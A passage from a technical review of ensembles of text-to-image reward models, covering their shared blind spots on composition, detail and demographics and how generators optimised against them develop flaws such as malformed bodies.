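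More votes cannot settle a pair on which people are evenly divided. Of the 51 items that all nine of Kohli's models got wrong, 22 had no label chosen by at least half of the 100 annotators. A developer should therefore report joint mistakes separately for pairs with a clear human preference, where those mistakes are most likely to be real errors.

Afrin and Shihab's two-reference method also works here if the developer checks each of two members against a different group of annotators. However, wrong labels then shrink the measured covariance to (1 − 2f)² times its true value if both groups mislabel at rate f. The developer has to divide the measured covariance by this factor, which is 0.58 when f is 12%.

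### How many pairs to label

Kohli's estimate of the effective number stabilized at a sample size of about 200 to 300 items. Joint failures are rarer, so estimating their rate takes more data. If all members fail on 31 of 200 pairs, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 11% to 21%. With 155 of 1,000, it narrows to about 13% to 18%. Finding no joint failures in a small sample is only weak evidence that they are rare. Chen found none in 130 multiple-choice science questions answered by 52 models, but the interval still reached 3%.

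Adding members does not enlarge the sample, because their votes on one pair are related. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 comparisons judged by ten models and tested whether the models preferred one set of answers to another. Treating all 1,000 votes as independent gave a significant result in 79% of draws, while treating each comparison as one observation did so in 52%. A developer can calculate an interval for the effective number by resampling the labelled pairs with replacement many times and recalculating the number each time, as Kohli did. If several pairs share a prompt, resampling whole prompts is safer.

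Even 1,000 pairs may contain few examples of a particular flaw. If hands are clearly visible in 5% of them, only 50 pairs can show whether the members make the same mistakes about hands. Testing a suspected blind spot therefore requires pairs chosen for that purpose.

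## Probing members for known blind spots

Researchers have assembled test material for three suspected weaknesses of CLIP- and BLIP-based reward models: how they handle the arrangement and number of objects, richly detailed pictures, and the race and gender of the people shown. A developer can run these probes on every ensemble member without collecting new votes. But someone must decide which score should be higher in each probe, and that decision is harder to defend for detail and demographics.

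### Composition, position and counting

CLIP's pretraining rarely requires it to learn which words in a caption belong together. For a picture captioned "a red hat and a blue coat", the other texts in the batch describe things like dogs, kitchens and football matches, and hardly any will be "a blue hat and a red coat". A text vector that records only the presence of red, blue, a hat and a coat is therefore enough to find the right picture nearly every time.

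*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) describes the result as CLIP treating a picture or a text as an unordered set of concepts. As the title indicates, the problem appears when CLIP compares a picture with a text, not within either one alone. If the picture and text vectors each still encode which colour belongs to which object, better training of the comparison could recover that information. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reviews earlier tests and finds similar failures with spatial relations, negation and counting.

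In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su and colleagues tested whether reward models have the same weakness. They held the picture fixed and varied the prompt, reversing the usual comparison. The model is right if it scores the correct prompt higher than an incorrect one, so guessing yields 50%. Since both scores are for the same picture, attractive colours or a lack of artefacts cannot decide the outcome.

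The material came from existing tests of visual understanding. Winoground pairs two pictures with two captions that contain the same words in a different order. SugarCrepe pairs a correct caption with one in which something has been added, replaced or swapped. WhatsUp tests positions, such as whether one object is above another, and CV-Bench and CountBench test counting.

| Model | Winoground | SugarCrepe, additions | SugarCrepe, swaps | WhatsUp | CV-Bench, counting | CountBench |
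|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 55.4% | 89.9% | 71.9% | 48.9% | 57.8% | 82.6% |
| PickScore | 54.6% | 81.6% | 64.9% | 50.6% | 52.8% | 73.8% |
| HPSv2 | 54.2% | 91.9% | 67.0% | 50.0% | 56.2% | 79.9% |
| ImageReward | 56.8% | 96.1% | 83.9% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 63.4% |
| HPSv3 | 66.9% | 79.9% | 72.1% | 85.9% | 62.7% | 87.2% |

The first four models score 54–57% on Winoground and 49–52% on WhatsUp, but 82–96% on SugarCrepe's additions. A model that treats a caption as a bag of words would produce this contrast. It could detect an added object because the caption then contains a word that doesn't match the picture, but it would miss a swap of two colours because the caption still contains the same words.

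The Winoground figures look higher than those usually published because the original scoring is stricter. *Winoground* (2022) gives a model credit for an item only if it picks the right caption for both pictures, and a model that guesses would do this a quarter of the time. Some items also test more than word order. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) describes labels for items that require reading non-literally or understanding symbolic content, such as a child's drawing. A model that fails on those items may still bind colours to objects correctly.

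ImageReward does much better than the three CLIP-based scorers on swaps. This is consistent with BLIP's cross-attention and its pretraining on plausible but mismatched image-text pairs. On CountBench, however, ImageReward is the weakest of the five. ImageReward averages 68.5% and CLIP 68.2% across all eight tests that Su and colleagues ran, so the averages alone would hide how differently the two models behave.

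### What near-chance accuracy means for an average

Suppose four members cannot detect position at all. When two pictures differ only in position and some irrelevant details, each member chooses based on those details. All four are wrong on about 6% of pairs if their choices are independent, and on 50% if their choices are identical. Their average is wrong half the time in both cases, because no member can detect position.

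Near-chance accuracy therefore shows that the members lack a signal, but only a joint-failure table can show whether they make the same mistakes. The missing signal still adds a shared error to their scores. If people like a picture more because its objects are in the right places, every member underrates the picture by that extra liking, apart from any other errors in its score.

Averaging can strengthen a weak signal. But if each ensemble member were right 55% of the time and all mistakes were independent, a majority vote would need more than 160 members to be right 90% of the time.

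Best-of-n results show how little some of these models help with composition. Su and colleagues used GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether a picture contains the requested objects, colours, positions and numbers. With the generator FLUX.1-Schnell, they compared choosing from 4 candidates with choosing from 50:

| Scorer | Correct pictures, best of 4 | Correct pictures, best of 50 |
|---|---|---|
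| PickScore | 70.1% | 71.6% |
| HPSv2 | 70.0% | 71.8% |
| ImageReward | 71.1% | 74.9% |
| CLIP | 70.8% | 75.7% |

PickScore and HPSv2 gained less than two percentage points from over twelve times as many candidates. They gained more with a weaker generator, SD-Turbo, where PickScore rose from 53.0% to 60.0% and HPSv2 from 52.9% to 57.9%. GenEval also includes easier checks, such as whether an object appears, so these gains do not show that either model can judge position.

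### Prompt offsets can distort the probe

Scoring the same picture against two prompts removes one confound but introduces another, because Bradley-Terry training leaves undetermined a constant offset shared by all of a prompt's scores. The offset cancels when comparing pictures for the same prompt, but it can affect which of two prompts scores higher.

Pictures A and B have matching captions a and b. A hypothetical model adds 0.2 to the score when picture and caption match, and 0.5 to every score for caption b.

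| | Caption a | Caption b |
|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Picture B | 0.0 | 0.7 |

With the picture fixed, the model scores caption b higher both times and is right only once. With the caption fixed, it scores the correct picture higher both times. Its 50% accuracy on the first test would suggest that it can't detect differences in composition, but it would still work well for best-of-n selection, which also compares pictures for a fixed caption.

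A developer can avoid this problem with Winoground, which supplies two pictures and two captions per item. Adding the scores of the two correct pairings and subtracting those of the two incorrect ones cancels the prompt offsets and each picture's overall appeal. The example gives 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and a positive result means that the model distinguishes the correct pairings from the incorrect ones.

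Offsets are unlikely to explain all the poor results. CLIP is also near chance on Winoground and WhatsUp, even though its contrastive training compares different texts for the same picture. Offsets are a more serious concern for models trained only on preferences, and for any comparison of such a model with its backbone before preference training.

### Preference training as a second cause

HPSv3 is built on a vision-language model and judges position much better than the older models do, but Su and colleagues argue that preference training damaged its visual skills. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they take to be HPSv3's base model, by asking it whether a picture was a good image of the prompt and using the probability of "Yes" as the score. It reached 83.4% on Winoground, against 66.9% for HPSv3, and 97.0% on WhatsUp, against 85.9%. On ImageReward's test set of human choices, HPSv3 scored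 higher, with 66.8% against 56.6%.

Part of this gap may have other causes. Ma and colleagues report that they built HPSv3 from the older Qwen2-VL, so the model compared with HPSv3 may be stronger than the one they started with. The two models also compute their scores differently.

Two experiments with known base models are more convincing. Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-2B on ImageReward's preference data, and its average score on the eight visual tests fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. Its score on WhatsUp fell most, from 91.2% to 73.2%. With SmolVLM2, a vision-language model of a different design, the average fell from 76.1% to 69.4%.

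They trace the loss to the structure of preference data. One can split a reward score into two parts:

r(x, c) = a(x) + m(x, c)

Here x is the picture and c the prompt. The first part, a(x), is the picture's average score over all prompts and reflects general appeal. The second, m(x, c), is what depends on the prompt. For an ordinary preference pair with winner x_w and loser x_l, training raises

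[a(x_w) − a(x_l)] + [m(x_w, c) − m(x_l, c)]

The two pictures usually differ in style, artefacts and content at once. A model can therefore predict many choices from general appeal and neglect the prompt. If one picture instead comes with a correct prompt c_w and an incorrect one c_l, its general appeal cancels:

m(x, c_w) − m(x, c_l)

Only the part of the score that depends on the prompt is left, so the model has to learn what the picture shows. Such pairs also constrain the prompt offsets, which ordinary preference training does not.

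Su and colleagues call these shared-picture examples CrossPairs. They made 37,444 of them from existing datasets by swapping the attributes of two objects, reversing relations such as left and right, or changing a count by one. They mixed these with 119,765 ordinary preference pairs, so CrossPairs made up about a quarter of the training data.

| Test | Qwen3-2B before training | Preference pairs only | With CrossPairs |
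|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward's human choices | 55.3% | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Average of eight visual tests | 85.4% | 78.4% | 85.3% |
| Winoground | 75.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% |
| WhatsUp | 91.2% | 73.2% | 92.2% |
| CV-Bench, spatial relations | 87.3% | 78.9% | 74.5% |
| CV-Bench, counting | 60.4% | 59.0% | 71.7% |

Adding CrossPairs restores average accuracy but not accuracy on every skill. Winoground accuracy stays below that of the untrained model, and accuracy on CV-Bench's spatial relations drops further. The visual tests also resemble the CrossPairs in form, which favours the model trained on them. MJ-Bench is a more independent check, in which people judged which of two generated pictures better fitted a shared prompt. Adding CrossPairs raised accuracy on it from 62.4% to 68.0%. Prompt offsets cancel in this test, so the model must have become better at comparing pictures.

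Gentler training did not achieve the same result. When Su and colleagues changed fewer layers or limited the size of the updates, visual accuracy improved only slightly and preference accuracy fell. Training the model's probability of answering "Yes", instead of a new output layer, preserved most of its visual skill but lowered preference accuracy by about two percentage points. Teaching the same visual material as ordinary questions and answers gave an average of 82.2%, lower than CrossPairs.

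The two versions of the reward model predict ImageReward's human choices equally well, so this standard test would not have revealed the difference between them. The difference appeared when Su and colleagues used each version to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with reinforcement learning. The generator's GenEval accuracy fell from about 46% after 10 iterations to about 39% after 50 when the reward model had been trained only on preferences, but reached 61.5% with the CrossPairs version.

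CrossPairs use the same loss as ordinary preference data and do not require a network that can generate text, so a developer could add them to the training of a CLIP-based member. Su and colleagues point this out but did not test it, so it is unclear how much of the bag-of-words problem it would fix.

### Rich detail

The second suspected weakness is a dislike of detail. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that reward models built on CLIP and BLIP have an inherent flaw: they score richly detailed pictures too low. Their reasoning treats CLIP's score as a ratio of amounts of information:

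score ≈ I(v; t) / √( I(t) · [ I(v; t) + I(v | t) ] )

I(t) is the information in the prompt, I(v; t) is the information the picture and prompt share, and I(v | t) is the information in the picture that is not in the prompt. Once the picture shows everything described in the prompt, the shared information cannot increase, so more texture or background increases only the denominator. If the prompt contains 4 units of information and the picture shows all of them plus 12 others, the score is 4/√(4 · 16), or 0.50. With 32 others instead of 12, it falls to 4/√(4 · 36), or 0.33.

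This argument is only an analogy, because CLIP computes the angle between two vectors and does not measure information. It also conflicts with one of its own premises, Ba and colleagues' claim that CLIP's encoders keep only the minimal information needed to match pictures with texts. If that claim is true, much of the extra detail never reaches the picture vector and can't lower the score.

To test the claim, Ba and colleagues took 360,000 short prompts from the second version of Pick-a-Pic. Language models expanded these with descriptions of style and detail, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made one new picture from each expanded prompt. Each original prompt then had three pictures: the one a Pick-a-Pic user had rejected, the one the user had chosen, and the new one, which Ba and colleagues ranked highest.

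| Model | User's choice above rejected picture | New picture above user's choice |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| HPSv2 | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 50.9% | 77.8% |
| Ba and colleagues' combined model | 66.4% | 100% |

PickScore and HPSv2 score the detailed picture higher about three times out of four, while plain CLIP does so only about half the time, so these results do not support an inherent flaw in everything built on CLIP. If CLIP's pretraining creates a penalty for detail, preference training seems able to outweigh it. ImageReward changed much less. Its 58.0% is almost the same as the 58.3% for BLIP's own matching score without preference training.

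The meaning of the last column is also uncertain, because no person compared the new pictures with the old ones. Ba and colleagues had experts check a sample of 1,000, but only to see whether the prompts and pictures met their requirements. The new pictures also came from a more recent generator than those in Pick-a-Pic. A model could score them higher for their sharper rendering while still penalising detail, or score them by the generator's style rather than by quality. The combined model's perfect score suggests that the new pictures are easy to recognise. That model was less accurate than PickScore at predicting actual users' votes.

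In a further experiment, Ba and colleagues controlled for differences between generators by comparing scores within each one. They gave six generators 800 short prompts and expanded versions of the same prompts. For every generator, the pictures from the expanded prompts averaged lower on CLIP, BLIP's matching score, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore, but higher on the LAION predictor, which doesn't take the prompt as input.

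PickScore's drop ranged from 0.02 to 0.29, which under the Bradley-Terry formula corresponds to a 49% to 43% chance that a person would prefer the detailed picture. HPSv2's average fell by only 0.001 to 0.003, on a scale where typical scores are about 0.27. The members' scores therefore moved in the same direction here, but two of them moved only slightly.

It is unclear whether this shared lean is an error. Someone who types a short prompt may like the additional detail or may find that it departs from the request. Ba and colleagues provide indirect evidence that people like it. They trained a generator using a reward model that takes only the picture as input and had learned to favour their detailed examples. Ten annotators judged pictures for 300 prompts and preferred the trained generator's output to the original generator's 70.9% of the time. This result shows that one training method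 improved the pictures, but it doesn't show that each reward model misjudged particular ones.

A developer can run a better-controlled version of this test by using the same generator to make a sparse and a detailed picture for each prompt, then asking several people which they prefer. Some pairs should be ones where people prefer the sparse picture, such as pictures for a prompt that requests a simple logo. Otherwise, a member that always rewards detail would pass.

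### The people in the picture

The demographic probe tests whether a score changes with the perceived race or gender of the person pictured when the prompt mentions neither. Human votes cannot fully determine the right score, because the voters may share the bias. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the principle that optimising a measure of picture quality should not change these attributes.

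They used ReNO's gradient ascent on the starting noise, with one reward model at a time and three generators. First they searched for noise that produced a person of a particular race and gender from a neutral prompt, such as a doctor working in a hospital. They then raised the reward score for 100 steps and checked whether the person's apparent race or gender had changed. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with a simple formula that measures fine detail and is not learned from data.

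| Reward | Asian to White | Black to White | Latino to White | Female to male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 93.2% | 86.1% | 88.5% | 16.2% |
| ImageReward | 83.7% | 80.5% | 64.1% | 38.6% |
| CLIP | 40.1% | 32.8% | 35.9% | 25.8% |
| PickScore | 30.6% | 8.0% | 24.4% | 11.1% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 15.6% | 5.7% | 38.5% | 8.3% |
| Fine-detail formula | 15.0% | 10.4% | 33.3% | 8.8% |

HPSv2 and ImageReward are both strongly biased in the same direction on race, even though one uses CLIP and the other BLIP. PickScore has the same architecture as HPSv2 and probably the same starting weights, but its average is close to that of the unlearned formula, so the backbone alone cannot explain the bias. HPSv2 and ImageReward share a source of prompts and gave annotators similar instructions, but this experiment can't show whether either caused the bias.

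Whether the score is raised or lowered also matters. When Abdel Magid and colleagues lowered HPSv2's score, 74.2% of Black subjects and 69.4% of Asian subjects kept their apparent race, so moving the noise a long way is not enough to turn most faces White.

For prompts requesting full-body photographs of people doing everyday things, optimising PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as not safe for work by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. This was the largest increase for any of the reward models. A member that looks harmless on race can therefore be the worst on sexualisation, so developers need to test for both.

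Scores for sets of pictures that differ mainly in the person's race and gender show a similar pattern, even without any optimisation. HPSv2 and ImageReward generally ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person". CLIP generally ranked Black subjects last. VQAScore, which uses the probability that a vision-language model answers "Yes" when asked whether a picture shows the prompt, ranked White subjects highest for flattering prompts and much lower for unflattering ones. These are average ranks, so they show the direction of a bias but not its size.

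The measurement has two weak points. First, Abdel Magid and colleagues classified race and gender with a CLIP model, by comparing each picture with photographs of people who had reported their own. The classifier may therefore share errors with the CLIP-based reward models, so a sample of pictures labelled by people would be a useful check. Second, they used CLIP to find the starting noise. Noise chosen this way may be unstable, so that any optimisation tends to bring back the faces the generator usually produces. The unlearned formula gives a rough estimate of this effect, 10–33%, but the effect could be larger with a reward that changes the picture more.

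The preference data may contain part of the bias. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, report that White people account for 43% of ethnic preferences in HPSv2's data and 40% in Pick-a-Pic. One can't tell how much of this reflects the annotators' choices without knowing how often each group appeared in the images they were shown. Because the two figures are similar, they also do little to explain why HPSv2 and PickScore behave so differently.

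Cai and colleagues took pairs of images, one showing a man and the other a woman, and grouped them by activity. Annotators favoured men in 18 of 26 activities in HPSv2's data and women in 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic. The two datasets seem to lean in opposite directions, which would help an ensemble, but either count could plausibly be due to chance.

### Editing one feature of one picture

Matched pictures of different people still differ in small ways, such as earrings or background. Mingyang Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, avoided this by comparing versions of the same picture that differed only in skin lightness. Xu applied seven levels of lightness to 210 photographs of real faces and 54 generated faces, scored the resulting images for the prompt "a photo", and measured which skin tones best-of-4 selection favoured compared with random selection.

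On generated faces, selection with the LAION predictor shifted skin tone by 26 degrees towards darker skin on a standard scale, or about one step on a common six-step classification. The shift disappeared on real faces. HPSv2 favoured darker skin on generated faces (14 degrees) and slightly lighter skin on real ones (4 degrees). PickScore slightly favoured darker skin on both, and ImageReward showed no clear shift on either.

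Mingyang Xu concludes that tests on generated faces are misleading. That is reasonable for how these models judge real people, but an image ensemble mostly scores generated pictures. The results on generated faces may therefore be more relevant to its developer, provided the faces come from the generator in use. The results also suggest that HPSv2's preference for White faces is not simply a preference for lighter skin, because it favoured darker skin on generated faces.

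Tests that use edited pictures need a control, since a model may react to the editing itself. The LAION predictor and PickScore generally scored the original photograph higher than versions with lighter or darker skin. When Mingyang Xu applied the same change in lightness to everything except the skin, scores fell by about as much. Without this control, a developer could mistake the effect of editing for an effect of skin tone.

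PickScore and HPSv2 may share a blind spot for blur. In another control, which blurred the whole photograph, both scored strongly blurred faces higher than the originals, while ImageReward and the LAION predictor scored them lower. Mingyang Xu treats HPSv2's change of 0.013 as negligible next to PickScore's 0.354, but the two models use different scales. HPSv2's scores are normally plain cosines of about 0.27, whereas PickScore multiplies its cosine by about 100. On PickScore's scale, HPSv2's increase would be about 1.3 points, nearly four times PickScore's own.

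ImageReward's score fell by only 0.16. If a developer multiplied HPSv2's cosine by 100 and took a plain average of the three scores, the blurred faces would score higher.

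## Testing the ensemble while a generator is optimised against it

A developer can look for unknown weaknesses in an ensemble by deliberately optimising a generator against it and watching which flaws appear in the pictures. A probe can find only a weakness that someone already suspects, and a fixed test set holds only pictures that existed before optimisation began. Suppose a generator adds unrequested, garbled text to one picture in a thousand. A test set of 1,000 pairs will contain about two such pictures, too few to show that the ensemble rewards the text. Reinforcement learning scores far more pictures (about 173,000 per run in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*), and if the ensemble does reward the text, most of the generator's pictures could contain it by the end of training.

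### How to run the test

The developer needs a generator, prompts like those users will write, and a source of judgement from outside the ensemble. The test has five steps:

1. Optimise the generator against each member alone and against the whole ensemble, using the same prompts, method and number of steps.
2. Save pictures at several stages of each run, including the start.
3. At each stage, ask people to compare the new pictures with the original generator's pictures for the same prompts. If that costs too much, use a judge of different ancestry at every stage and people at a few.
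4. Plot judged quality against the reward score. Reward hacking has set in where the score keeps rising while judged quality levels off or falls.
5. Look through the pictures from each stage, list the flaws that recur and count them. Count them in the original generator's pictures too.

The single-member runs show whether the ensemble beats its best member. They also help locate shared blind spots, because if a flaw grows in every run, no member penalises it enough.

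Judging the comparisons costs the most. With 200 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a 95% interval of about ±7 percentage points. Testing four members and an ensemble at each of five stages with that precision takes 5,000 comparisons.

Optimising the starting noise is a quick first test. Eyring and colleagues needed about 20 seconds per picture with the generator SD-Turbo and four reward models on one A100 graphics processor. At that rate, running a hundred prompts against each of five rewards would take less than three hours. An ensemble that passes may still fail as a training reward, because this method never changes the generator's weights.

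### Combining rewards under tight limits

In ReNO, Eyring and colleagues combined HPSv2, PickScore, CLIPScore and ImageReward, the first three of which use a CLIP ViT-H/14. On about 1,000 prompts, online workers preferred SD-Turbo's pictures with ReNO to those without it 77% of the time. They also preferred the ReNO pictures to those from SDXL, a larger generator that took 50 steps per picture, more than 60% of the time. On one measure, pictures for the same prompt also became less alike, with their average similarity falling from 0.77 to 0.71.

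But ReNO also restricts the search, through the 50-step limit and noise penalty described earlier and a cap on the length of each gradient. Eyring and colleagues illustrate the effect such limits can have with a deliberately crude reward for making a picture as blue or as red as possible. The car changed colour first and the background then began to change too, but the picture never became a single uniform colour.

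They also ran each reward alone and every combination under the same limits. The table gives some of the results. Its first column of scores shows the average of three results from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark that checks whether each object has the colour, shape or texture named in the prompt.

| Reward | Colour, shape and texture | LAION aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.522 | 5.647 |
| PickScore | 0.588 | 5.711 |
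| CLIPScore | 0.625 | 5.475 |
| HPSv2 | 0.625 | 5.752 |
| ImageReward | 0.705 | 5.611 |
| PickScore, CLIPScore and HPSv2 | 0.650 | 5.733 |
| HPSv2 and ImageReward | 0.715 | 5.692 |
| All four | 0.718 | 5.704 |

ImageReward alone achieved 94% of the full ensemble's gain on the prompt-matching score. Adding the other three members mainly raised the aesthetic score, which ImageReward alone had lowered slightly. HPSv2 and ImageReward together did almost as well as all four, while the three CLIP-based members together did only a little better than the best of them alone. This is the expected result if the CLIP-based members are largely redundant. But the weights also matter, because ImageReward has 62% of the total weight in the full ensemble once the scores are on a common range.

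The two evaluators are not neutral, because they use some of the same kinds of model as the ensemble. T2I-CompBench uses a BLIP model to answer questions about colours, shapes and textures, which may favour ImageReward, and the LAION predictor uses CLIP. GenEval uses an object detector instead, but Eyring and colleagues report its results only for the full ensemble. With that ensemble, SD-Turbo's overall GenEval score rose from 0.49 to 0.62. Its score for pictures with two requested objects rose from 0.51 to 0.82, but its score for positions rose only from 0.07 to 0.12. The small gain on positions fits the earlier probes, in which the same four scorers were near chance at judging position.

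None of the single rewards in the table led to a collapse when optimised alone. The worst side effect came from CLIPScore, which lowered the aesthetic score by 0.17. Combining rewards therefore seems to explain ReNO's better balance between prompt match and appearance, while the limits probably explain much of the absence of severe reward hacking, though how much is unknown without a run that removes them. The limits may not be enough for every reward. When Eyring and colleagues briefly tried the LAION predictor as the objective, its score rose but the pictures did not always look better.

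They also left out each reward in turn, optimised the other three, and checked whether the left-out score still rose. It did in 74% to 98% of pictures, depending on the reward and the generator, which they take as a sign of real improvement. But if all four reward models overrate vivid colour, optimising three of them will raise the fourth score as well. In this test, PixArt-α DMD ended with the highest reward scores of three generators but the lowest GenEval score. A rise in the left-out score is weak evidence of quality unless that model's errors differ from those of the others, although a fall is a useful warning.

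### Selecting among many pictures

Best-of-n selection is a different way of optimising against an ensemble. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compared ImageReward, CLIPScore, the LAION predictor and an ensemble of all three. Each member of the ensemble ranks the candidates, and the candidate with the best average rank is chosen, which avoids the problem of combining scores on different scales.

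FLUX.1-dev first generated 96 candidate images for each of 200 varied prompts. A Gemini model then rated the selected images from 0 to 100 on criteria such as visual quality and accuracy to the prompt. The average rating was 84.3 without selection, 86.0 with the LAION predictor, 86.2 with CLIPScore, 87.1 with ImageReward and 88.2 with the ensemble. Gemini is not a member of the ensemble and has a different origin, so these ratings are reasonable evidence that combining the models helped.

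On T2I-CompBench, ImageReward alone did better than the ensemble. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos, 2025) used the same kind of ensemble with another generator, Infinity. It also tried LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. The table shows results for the best of 64 pictures from FLUX.1-dev and the best of 195 from Infinity.

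| Category | FLUX.1-dev: ImageReward | FLUX.1-dev: ensemble | Infinity: ImageReward | Infinity: ensemble | Infinity: LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.830 | 0.820 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Shape | 0.627 | 0.596 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Texture | 0.736 | 0.720 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Position | 0.315 | 0.304 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Number | 0.679 | 0.662 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
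| Complex prompts | 0.381 | 0.375 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

ImageReward alone beat the ensemble in all six categories with FLUX.1-dev. With Infinity, it won in four, tied on number and lost on position. Ma, Tong and colleagues attribute the ensemble's weaker results to the LAION predictor, which scores images without using the prompt but counts for a third of the average rank. For example, if the best match to the prompt among 64 candidates ranks 1st with ImageReward, 2nd with CLIPScore and 40th with the LAION predictor, its average rank is 14.3, so it loses to a mediocre match that ranks 10th with all three.

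The BLIP model that checked colours, shapes and textures may again have favoured ImageReward. A separate detector checked positions, where ImageReward led only slightly with FLUX.1-dev and trailed with Infinity. LLaVA-OneVision was clearly best at positions, but it took 500 milliseconds per picture, compared with 25 for ImageReward.

Neither study used human judges. They also provide little evidence about reinforcement learning, because selection only chooses among pictures the generator ordinarily produces. When Ma, Tong and colleagues selected by the LAION predictor, the average CLIPScore fell only from 0.71 to 0.69.

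The pressure on an ensemble also depends on the search method, not only on the number of candidates. Riise and colleagues tried beam search, which builds each picture in 13 stages and continues only the most promising partial versions. With 390 candidates, best-of-n raised the LAION score from 6.06 to 7.19, while beam search raised it to 7.75. Developers should therefore test an ensemble with the search method they will use.

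### Structural flaws under every reward

Reinforcement learning can move a generator much further. Hong and colleagues trained the one-billion-parameter Janus-Pro in four ways: with HPSv2, with the object detector Grounding DINO, with the fine-tuned vision-language model ORM, and with HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together. They trained for about 3,000 steps and tracked eight scores throughout.

Training on a single reward mainly improved the scores most similar to it. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised that model's own score but lowered HPSv2, the LAION score and DeQA, a measure of picture quality. The pictures became simpler, with the requested objects in the centre. Training on HPSv2 had the opposite effect, and the tracked scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Training on the combined rewards gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the pictures still had the excessive colours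 described earlier.

PickScore did not rise consistently in any of the runs, even the one trained against HPSv2, which probably started from the same weights. In ReNO, however, PickScore rose for most pictures when it was left out of the optimisation. A related model's score can therefore be informative when it doesn't rise, even though a rise would prove little.

Malformed objects and bodies appeared under all four rewards, including rackets with impossible shapes, people with extra limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues describe this as a systematic blind spot in current rewards. On the 202 test pairs described at the start, with a tie counted as half right, HPSv2 was right 53% of the time, the LAION predictor 42% and ImageReward 68%. Two models not listed there, DeQA and UnifiedReward, reached 51% and 65%.

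HPSv2 uses CLIP, Grounding DINO is a detector and ORM is a vision-language model, so ensemble members can share a blind spot without sharing a backbone. The blind spot more likely comes from the tasks these models learned. A detector has to find a tennis racket, and a bent racket is still easy to recognise. ORM has to decide whether the picture matches the prompt, and prompts rarely say that a person should have two arms. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly found that language reward models with separate pretraining could still reward the same flaws.

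Grounding DINO gave different scores on only 59 of the 202 pairs, but it was right on 46 of them, or 78%. It tied on the rest, so another model's scores can be used there. If HPSv2 were used for those tied pairs and had its usual accuracy on them, the combination would be right on about 61% of all pairs. That is better than either model alone but far from reliable, which may be why adding the detector helped without removing the flaws.

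### A reward model for the missing signal

Hong and colleagues then built ArtifactReward to detect these flaws directly. It asks the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts and uses the probability of "no", relative to "yes", as the score. Instead of changing the model's weights, they improved the wording of the question with about 200 labelled pictures:

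1. Score the current wording by how much probability the model gives to the correct labels.
2. Collect pictures that it classifies wrongly.
3. Have a language model explain the mistakes and rewrite the question.
4. Keep the best versions and repeat.

The first wording was only a question about artefacts that look unrealistic. The final wording lists irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to the model to ignore deliberate artistic effects.

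ArtifactReward was right on 80% of the 202 pairs. If those pairs overlap with the pictures used to improve the wording, this figure is too high. The training results are a better measure of its value. Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to each training reward, and to the combination of HPSv2, Grounding DINO, ORM and a visual question-answering model used in an earlier system, T2I-R1. GPT-4o then judged the generators' pictures on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require general knowledge. The table gives the realism scores for both sizes of Janus-Pro.

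| Training reward | 1 billion: alone | 1 billion: with ArtifactReward | 7 billion: alone | 7 billion: with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPSv2 | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |
| T2I-R1 combination | 0.495 | 0.558 | 0.593 | 0.645 |

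For the smaller generator, realism rose under every reward, including those that left extra limbs and bent rackets in the pictures. A realism score covers more than structure, and a weak generator can improve a lot in other respects. It is unclear how many of the flaws came from training. Hong and colleagues found no meaningful rise in ArtifactReward's score during training with the existing rewards, so those rewards failed to remove the flaws. Showing that they added flaws would require counting the flaws in the original generator's pictures as well.

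The larger generator started with higher realism, which fell when the generator was optimised against either HPSv2 or Grounding DINO alone. This fits reward hacking better. Optimising against both together raised realism to 0.570, which is the best argument in these experiments for combining rewards. The improvement over the original generator is small, but each reward apparently prevented some of the loss that the other would have caused.

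For the smaller generator, adding Grounding DINO to HPSv2 raised realism by 0.029, while adding ArtifactReward raised it by 0.125. The gain from ArtifactReward was smaller on a second benchmark, where fine-tuned language models judged clarity, authenticity and appearance. Adding it to HPSv2 raised the smaller generator's score from 0.424 to 0.446, but adding it to both HPSv2 and Grounding DINO raised the score only from 0.448 to 0.449. ArtifactReward also lowered the WISE aesthetic score in most set-ups that included HPSv2, probably because the colours became less intense.

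### Failures that remained under a mixed reward

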